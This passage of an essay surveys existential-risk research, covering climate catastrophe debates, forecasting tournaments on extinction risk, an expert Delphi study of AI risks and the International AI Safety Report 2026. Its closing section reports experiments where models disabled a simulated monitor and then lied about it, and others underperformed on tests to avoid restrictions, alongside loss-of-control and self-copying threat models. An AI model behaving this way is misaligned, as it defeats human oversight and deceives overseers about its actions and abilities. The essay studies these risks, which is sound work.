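*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of thinking to global warming. Luke Kemp worked at CSER, but most of his ten co-authors came from outside existential risk studies. They included leading climate scientists, a health researcher and an anthropologist, so the group resembled the pooled panel. The paper argued that scientists had neglected the worst cases, including societal collapse and human extinction. It proposed research on extreme long-term climate change, how warming could cause mass death, how fragile societies are, and how all of this might combine with other dangers. It also called for a special report on catastrophic climate change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

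Some of Kemp and colleagues' figures show why combinations of risks matter. The yearly chance that the four main maize-producing regions lose more than a tenth of their production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. A country can usually import food after a bad harvest, but this is much harder if the main growing regions have little to sell. Kemp and colleagues also projected that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places are in countries that are already politically unstable. The projection shows where heat and instability might coincide, but it doesn't estimate how often heat would cause a state to collapse.

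Climate scientists gave the article a mixed reception. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022), Nigel Arnell of the University of Reading called the authors "broadly right". He thought there were more studies of high emissions than they recognised, but agreed that those studies had mostly ignored how one failure leads to another. Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London supported the call for research and noted that the article didn't yet provide answers or new data. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, agreed that the research was needed but worried it could make climate change seem unsolvable.

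The disaster researcher Ilan Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, objected that his field had long accepted the main point. Researchers had published on rare, severe disasters since at least the 1970s, and Kemp's group cited little work from the twentieth century. In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), Kemp and his co-authors answered that climate researchers rarely applied these ideas and few of the older works considered human extinction. Kelman showed that the general idea was old, but researchers can accept that rare disasters matter without knowing whether global warming could cause one.

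In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) denied that scientists had neglected the worst cases. About half of the scenarios mentioned in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts were versions of its highest-emissions scenario, which many researchers now consider implausible. They also considered the scenario behind the projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat implausible, because it assumed a coal-dependent world with no climate policy. They added that exaggerated fears can do harm. In the 1960s and 1970s, mistaken predictions of catastrophic overpopulation helped lead several countries to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion.

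In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and his co-authors said that their critics had confused high warming with catastrophe. Modest warming could be disastrous for a fragile society, and moderate emissions could produce high warming if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. They divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. They calculated that even if each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, the overall chance of catastrophe is 5%.

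That calculation assumes that one layer failing is enough to cause catastrophe. But *Climate Endgame* is largely about failures that combine, as when extreme heat strikes an unstable country. If all five layers had to fail, and each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe would be one in 10 billion. If a failure in one layer makes failures in the others more likely, the chance that all five fail rises towards 1%. The chance that at least one fails drops from 5% towards 1%, because the failures tend to happen together. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing which combinations are dangerous and how strongly the layers affect each other. CSER's approach is supposed to provide this knowledge, but Kemp and colleagues only proposed ways to look for it.

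They fairly described their article as a rationale, a set of terms and a sample approach. Most of its evidence came from the component subjects. An existential risk researcher seems to have helped specialists take up a question most of them had left alone, which is useful but doesn't show that he knew the answer.

### AI catastrophe without a takeover

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied similar reasoning to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent machine suddenly seizing control, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

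Suppose a severe attack on the power grid has a 1% chance each year, and a healthy society would recover from 99% of such attacks. The risk of permanent collapse is then one in 10,000 a year. Now suppose AI-generated fraud and propaganda destroy so much trust in government that society would recover from only 90% of attacks. The risk rises to one in 1,000 a year, although attacks are no more frequent. AI is responsible for nine tenths of this risk, but a table that sorts risks by immediate cause would list all of it under attacks on the grid.

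Researchers may find it easier to get evidence about accumulative catastrophes. A machine that hides its intentions might give no warning, whereas political scientists can already measure trust in government and economists can measure losses from fraud. However, almost any harm from AI could contribute to a later collapse, so the idea can explain too much. Societies also repair themselves. Banks improve their defences against fraud, for example, and voters learn to distrust fake videos. Someone who predicts an accumulative catastrophe has to show that the damage will outpace the repairs and estimate how much damage a society can take.

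### Whose values define a catastrophe

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI when she and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field's most influential publications share a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism that holds that the distant future can matter more than anything else.

These beliefs affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes permanent stagnation, so a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject this. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

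Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular belief can be true. They object to a small, unrepresentative group deciding which risks everyone should take, especially when the group advises governments and gets much of its money from billionaires. Researchers could answer that they only offer advice and leave the decisions to others. Cremer and Kemp reply that these researchers deliberately seek influence, and that the British prime minister and the UN have already taken up their ideas.

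Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. To avoid building particular values into the definition, he left it to later generations to decide what that potential is. He argued that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what that potential is.

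They concede that nearly everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as nuclear winter, so Ord's plan works for those. It works less well when protecting people from one danger creates another. Bostrom has discussed using constant surveillance of everyone to stop individuals from building weapons of mass destruction. People might disagree about whether a world government with that power would prevent an existential catastrophe or be one.

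Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of what could cause extinction or a global catastrophe from the ethics of extinction and of different futures. They also want a more diverse field and democratic discussion of its policy proposals. *Climate Endgame* partly follows this advice. It defines global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, with severe disruption to systems such as food supply, within years or decades. This definition makes it much easier to tell whether a disaster qualifies. But Kemp and colleagues admit that their thresholds are partly arbitrary and words such as "plausible" and "significant" in their other definitions are still ambiguous.

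### The complaint about risk assessment

Cremer and Kemp's other main complaint is that the field estimates risk badly. This complaint would remain even if everyone had the same values and agreed to study only the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years. They say that the field's best-known books treat risk as a list of hazards and ignore what disaster researchers have learned about exposure, vulnerability and response. For example, the upper limit on natural extinction risk derived from humanity's long survival assumes that people are as vulnerable now as in the Palaeolithic. Modern cities depend on electricity and imported food, though they also have vaccines and weather forecasts.

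They also argue that looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone favours speculative dangers. Scientists know enough about climate change to rule out some of the ways it might cause extinction, but nobody can rule out much about an AI system that doesn't exist yet. They warn that researchers who work like this "will end up writing science fiction". They want the field to ask how much each process adds, directly or indirectly, to the overall chance of extinction.

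This criticism is fair when researchers treat a lack of evidence as a sign of danger. But new technologies have no record of past disasters, so ranking dangers by the quality of the data would put theirs at the bottom until they had done serious harm. Cremer and Kemp suggest setting a minimum standard of plausibility. The evidence about AI has also grown since they wrote, and now includes the break-in at Hugging Face.

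A more complex risk assessment could easily be less accurate, though Cremer and Kemp expect it to be more accurate. An analyst who treats ten hazards separately needs ten probabilities, but those hazards also form 45 pairs, and 1,013 combinations of two or more in all. If the analyst has to guess most of the figures, the errors may outweigh the gain in realism. Studying only the most important interactions would keep the work manageable, but analysts would first have to identify them.

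Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop a technology. They point to a 1976 treaty against hostile uses of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it. They say existential risk researchers are often willing to restrict dangerous experiments on viruses but not to restrict AI, and suspect this is because AI is central to the future these researchers want. Bostrom is a partial counterexample, since he said in 2014 that AI should arrive a little later than it otherwise would, though a slight delay is far short of a ban.

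Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type" and accept that individual authors depart from it, though some defenders may feel it is a caricature. An objection to transhumanism therefore doesn't apply to a longtermist who isn't a transhumanist. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about hazard lists applies more widely, because people with very different values can make the same mistake.

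The two complaints need different remedies. A citizens' assembly could discuss whether constant surveillance would be worse than a 1% risk of extinction, but it would need biologists and security experts to improve the 1% estimate. Their expertise wouldn't settle whether the surveillance was acceptable. In practice, values and evidence also affect each other, because researchers tend to study the dangers they care about most.

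### Signs of a discipline

CSER now has many of the features of an established university subject. In 2024 its researchers published *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which reprints both Avin's scheme and *Democratising Risk*. Its master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, took its first students in autumn 2025. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page. She had already written with Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons. The donor Carl Feinberg has paid for a permanent professorship. In Cambridge in America's *Carl Feinberg*, the astronomer Martin Rees calls the gift a step towards making CSER "a permanent feature of the University".

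These are signs that Cambridge accepts the subject, and they may protect CSER from being closed, as FHI was. They are weak evidence of how much CSER's researchers know, because universities can accept a subject whose claims are false, as medieval universities did in teaching astrology for centuries.

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Florian Jehn and colleagues found 3,437 documents that mentioned global catastrophic risk or existential risk, with about 150 new ones appearing each year. They grouped documents that cited many of the same sources and found ten clusters, some of which corresponded to particular dangers, such as AI, climate change and pandemics. Most of the research came from the United States and Britain, and a small group of authors had written much of it. The clusters suggest that people who study different dangers still rely largely on different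 literatures, although CSER's approach depends on connecting them. The count is a rough guide, because it includes any document that used the terms and leaves out work by climate scientists or virologists who studied the same dangers without using them.

A discipline also needs agreed ways to find mistakes. Existential risk researchers have these for mathematical arguments. When Kent found a loophole in Tegmark and Bostrom's argument about colliders, Tegmark and Bostrom could check his reasoning and change their paper. The dispute over *Climate Endgame* was harder to settle because the two sides counted different things. Burgess and colleagues counted mentions of emissions scenarios, while Kemp and colleagues relied on counts of how often reports discussed each level of warming. The two sides could in principle agree on what to count, but they would find it much harder to agree on what evidence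 would show that a society is less fragile than Kemp and colleagues fear.

People connected with CSER have recognised the problem. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) reports on an exercise in which participants wrote stories about possible futures for their own research community. It concludes that the field, then about 20 years old, needed ways to resolve conflicts and should think more about what it wanted to achieve and how to tell whether it was making progress.

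CSER's claim is easier to test than most of FHI's, because smaller disasters happen every year. Before a hurricane season, CSER's researchers could predict which services would fail in a major storm, in what order, and which official responses would make things worse. A panel of engineers, doctors and emergency planners could make its own predictions from the same information. If CSER's researchers did better over many storms, that would be good evidence that they understand how failures combine, though this skill might not apply in a disaster large enough to threaten civilisation.

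## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its later scoring

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the probability of global catastrophe and human extinction and tried to change each other's minds. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, saw that many people cited Ord's table in *The Precipice* although it contained only one person's forecasts. They could find no survey that had asked a large group the same carefully defined questions about all the major risks.

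The organisers had some connection with existential risk studies. Three months before the tournament began, FHI published Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) as a technical report. It argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because forecasters find out too slowly whether they were right.

### How the tournament worked

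The superforecasters had earned their title by accurately forecasting, over a year or two, things like foreign elections and the price of gold. The experts applied to take part. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. AI experts worked with experts on disease, climate and nuclear weapons. In the third stage, the organisers merged teams of experts with teams of superforecasters. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers asked them to explain their reasons.

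The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant answered the questions about existential risk and a random selection of shorter-term questions on subjects such as AI progress. "Catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions that run past 2030. Participants predicted each other's forecasts and earned more if their predictions were accurate. If participants expect the others to think carefully, a good way to predict their answers is to work out the right answer themselves. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

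### The main results

The table below gives the median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and Karger's interview. The expert medians in the first two rows are for all the experts, and those in the AI and nuclear rows are for specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
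| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about natural hazards, which have long records. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts were not simply bad at handling small probabilities. The groups differed about unprecedented dangers, most of all about AI.

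Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, summarises the teams' arguments. Those who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Others answered that AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Going by the medians, superforecasters thought fewer than one in five AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and AI experts about one in four.

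Superforecasters agreed with Ord that AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but ranked the other risks differently. In a survey after the tournament, they put extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics was more than 30 times his estimate for nuclear war. His figures also cover outcomes short of extinction, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

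Although their probabilities differed, both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, or of 100 new researchers, for reducing existential risk. When the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first. The superforecasters may have thought AI was the more neglected of the two.

### The small group whose expertise is in dispute

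The 6% figure combines forecasts from people with very different claims to knowledge. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI and 14 in nuclear risk. Another 15 were general existential risk experts, and most of the rest studied disease or climate. The 15 generalists matter most here because theirs is the expertise the critics question.

The generalists' forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 were closer together than any other group's, mostly within a factor of 10 to 100. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The generalists might agree because they share knowledge, or only because they have read the same books and worked in the same places.

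Fifteen people are too few to show precisely what a profession believes. If the organisers had drawn them at random, the profession's true median would lie between their fourth-lowest and fourth-highest answers about 96% of the time, and those two answers can be far apart. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the upper end of the generalists' 95% interval for total extinction risk was five times the lower end. The ratio was three for specialists and two for superforecasters.

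The organisers did not select participants at random, and they acknowledged that the experts who signed up might not represent their fields. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably more open than most to unusual ideas.

The experts' links to effective altruism may help explain why their AI estimates were higher than the superforecasters'. Only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts. But these links don't explain everything, because nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at about five times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from the same cause, although effective altruists usually worry less about nuclear war than about AI or engineered pandemics.

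The AI experts may not have known much about machine learning either. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants and noticed nobody among them with substantial machine learning expertise. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. The institute's comparison between "AI experts" and superforecasters may therefore be a poor guide to what people who build AI systems think.

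Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Differences in knowledge of AI alone would not easily explain this pattern, and some participants may think the world is more fragile than others do.

The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to one in 30 million. An institute employee told a reader that this probably affected the tournament less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader replied that superforecasters' estimates could still fall a thousandfold, a much smaller drop than the public's but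 enough to transform the results. The institute had not tested the effect on experts or superforecasters. Comparing the groups' answers with each other is therefore safer than treating any of them as the actual level of risk.

Some researchers use the tournament's figures anyway. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy calls its forecasts the gold standard for estimating the future risk of biological catastrophe but warns that they aren't necessarily correct.

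### Why so few people changed their minds

The tournament was a rough real-life version of the pooled panel, since specialists in several subjects shared evidence and heard each other's arguments for months. But the participants hardly changed their forecasts and still disagreed at the end, so it is unclear which forecast an existential risk researcher would have to beat.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing all the evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits that explanation. These participants also overestimated how worried other people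 were.

The tournament's format may be partly to blame. McCluskey thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and he would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human abilities. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress looked like earlier hype, and he could not get them to examine the evidence closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates and having forgotten the details by then. The institute contacted a few forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates.

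Reciprocal scoring did not settle who was right. In both groups, the people best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. But the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' views, and superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have often discussed forecasts together, so they may simply know each other's opinions well.

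Other skilled forecasters also gave higher figures. Alexander compared the tournament with Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the estimate for a very similar global catastrophe was 30% in the summer of 2022, against the superforecasters' 9%. He suspected that Metaculus attracts people who are already worried about existential risk. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and the tournament led him to lower it only to between 20% and 25%, because he found the sceptics' arguments weak.

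### The first scores

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the short-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

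| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The olympiad result was about 3.7 times (8.6/2.3) as likely on the experts' view of how fast AI would improve as on the superforecasters' view, so a reader who began with no preference between the two views should now favour the experts' by about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this exaggerates the evidence, because the same unexpectedly fast progress in AI probably explains all four.

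The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions, on which they were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule that nothing would change or one that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, although there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

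The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Forecasters who were less wrong about AI progress are not necessarily right about extinction. Predicting a test score requires judging how fast language models will improve, while predicting extinction also requires judging whether developers could control a far more capable system, whether governments would intervene, and whether anyone would survive if they failed.

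The institute's survey after the tournament helps to separate these questions. The institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could replace human labour entirely, or would transform the world just as deeply. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now admits having badly underestimated AI could therefore still put the risk at a sixth of an AI expert's estimate. The institute did not ask about such systems arriving by 2030, which would leave much less time to make them safe.

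These scores don't show whether existential risk researchers forecast better than specialists. The institute's summary gives no separate score for the 15 general existential risk experts. It reports that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. With so few people in each group, only a very large advantage would have been clear.

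More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The organisers chose Bostrom as the judge, which suggests that they trusted him to recognise such a system, but his verdict would not test any of his predictions about its dangers.

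### A longer argument between 22 people

McCluskey's wish for a more focused debate partly came true when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. The institute reports that the worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

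Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants largely understood each other's arguments by the end, so he doesn't think carelessness explains the disagreement. He had hoped they disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, since events could then settle the matter. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Even the best crux would narrow the initial gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one, on average across its possible answers.

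One crux shows why the figure is so small. The crux is whether an independent evaluator such as METR will conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below the other group's initial estimate. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance of this happening, so the expected rise is 1% of 0.9 percentage points, or less than a hundredth of a point.

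Another important crux for the worried group was whether two major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year by 2030. Such a war might lead governments to spend heavily on AI and neglect its dangers. Judging this risk would require expertise on war, to predict whether one will happen, and on AI, to estimate how much the war would speed up its development.

Both groups thought AI would very likely (88% and 90%) outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100. Their estimates of the risk from AI were also much closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause one of a set of very bad outcomes within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Rodriguez concluded that the sceptics mainly expected the danger to come later.

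Part of the explanation is that the questions also differed. The outcomes for the next 1,000 years included the loss of at least half the world's population together with a large fall in human wellbeing, even if humanity later recovered. Spread evenly over ten centuries, the sceptics' 30% would be about 3.5% per century, roughly 30 times their estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics must expect the danger to grow, or think that most of the bad outcomes would fall short of an existential catastrophe, or both.

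The difference affects what to do now. Someone who expects the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave much of the work to people who will understand the technology better. Someone who thinks the danger is near but survivable might put more money into food stores and emergency planning.

### The expert panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy answer new questions about the future of AI roughly every month. The panel is much larger than the tournament's group of about 30 AI experts, and its members will learn sooner how accurate they were.

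In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that other people's estimates range from a few years to centuries, depending on who is asked and on the definition of advanced AI. Dates from the new panel will therefore be hard to compare with the tournament's unless the institute uses the same definition.

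## AI risk assessed by panels of specialists

The 2022 tournament asked every participant about human extinction, whatever their subject. Governments more often divide a large scientific question among specialists, as they do for climate change through the IPCC. Each group assesses the part it knows, and reviewers check the result. By mid-2026 there were several assessments of this kind for AI. If they assess the overall risk well, there is less need for a field of generalists.

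### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm 24 AI risks would do over the next five years. The 24 risks came from an MIT project that had sorted 1,725 documented risks into groups. They range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

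The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously so that they don't defer to a famous name. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings and could explain them. In October, and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's answers, read other people's reasons and could revise their own ratings. This allowed experts to find out if they disagreed only because they had read a question differently. Of all the experts, 79% took part in all three rounds.

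To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and people other professionals had recommended, and asked these people to suggest colleagues. They also approached professional networks and let others nominate themselves on a public form. About 20% of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues took part. Except when naming their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

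For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks and once assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

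| Risk | Experts in the area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts estimated that, without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With new measures, they put only five at 10% or more, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), but none below 5%. They thought users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while governments and the developers of general-purpose AI had most of the responsibility for dealing with them.

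### How to read the percentages

These catastrophes are much smaller than the ones existential risk researchers usually study. Hurricane Katrina did enough damage to pass the $100 billion threshold. The top level of the scale covers both disasters of that size and threats to humanity's existence, so the ratings can't be used to calculate a probability of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting exercises gave figures of only 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030, partly because they used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths.

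The percentages are also averages, so a few high answers can raise them a lot. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the average is about 11%, although nearly everyone thinks the risk is small. The experts in the study disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic level was.

Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and that people may be especially worried about their own area. If 200 of 1,000 experts put a risk at 40% and the other 800 put it at 5%, the average is 12%. If half the worried experts answer a survey but only a tenth of the others do, the response rate is 18%, close to the rate in the study, and the average answer is 24%.

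Restricting experts to their own areas also makes the ranking less reliable. The 34 people who rated environmental harm may have used the scale differently from the 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts chose their three main concerns from the full list, relying too much on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. That could mean the specialists underrated it or everyone else overrated it.

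### Why the ratings give no total

Suppose two companies are racing and one releases an AI system too early. Regulators miss the danger, and a terrorist uses the system to make a virus that kills two million people. Experts on competition, governance failures, dangerous capabilities and weapons could each count this disaster under their own heading. Saeri and colleagues say their own risk categories overlap and interact, and that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both of the top two risks.

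They warn readers not to conclude that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they did not ask about that probability and expect catastrophes to be correlated. The published ratings are compatible with very different values for it. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If dangerous capabilities played a part in every catastrophe, the chance would be only 21.5%, the figure for that risk alone.

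Saeri and colleagues could have obtained an overall probability by also asking all 272 experts how likely AI was to cause any catastrophe by 2030. But they wanted to help companies and governments decide which risks to deal with first, and they could rank the risks without an overall probability.

Existential risk researchers took part in the study. Its co-authors, many of whom were also on the expert panel, include Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, who now works at another Cambridge centre, and two people from Convergence Analysis. Because the ratings were anonymous, nobody outside the research team can tell whether these researchers' answers differed from those of the other panelists. Saeri and colleagues also cite a model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to explain why a company that slows down for safety puts itself at a disadvantage while everyone shares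 the benefit. But they cite economists for the same point, and an economist on the panel could have supplied it.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of that assessment. More than 30 writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarised research published before December 2025. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a full draft, as did senior academics, civil society groups and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers had the final say and made no policy recommendations.

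The section closest to Bostrom's and Carlsmith's concerns covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity to do so.

Panels of specialists find early signs of the capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control. In one laboratory experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of it. Other models scored lower on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. This behavior resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but the evidence for it comes from machine learning experiments. Models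 still could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks.

An AI can develop a harmful tendency by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Where an AI is used also matters, because a customer service chatbot with no access to cloud computing has far fewer chances to copy itself than an agent that can rent computers.

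Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not bring about a loss of control, though the relevant capabilities were improving. They reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, that others thought it likely enough to deserve attention, and that some thought it could lead to human extinction. They did not decide between these views, and neither the section nor the executive summary gave a probability of catastrophe. An official reading them would still face Goldman's problem of deciding which experts to believe.

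The three conditions cover much the same ground as Carlsmith's early premises, but without his probabilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main gaps in the evidence include detailed models of how the danger could develop and estimates of the uncertainty. Carlsmith had attempted both five years earlier. However, some contributors had principled reasons to avoid an overall figure. Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Kapoor, one of the writers, both think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide governments.

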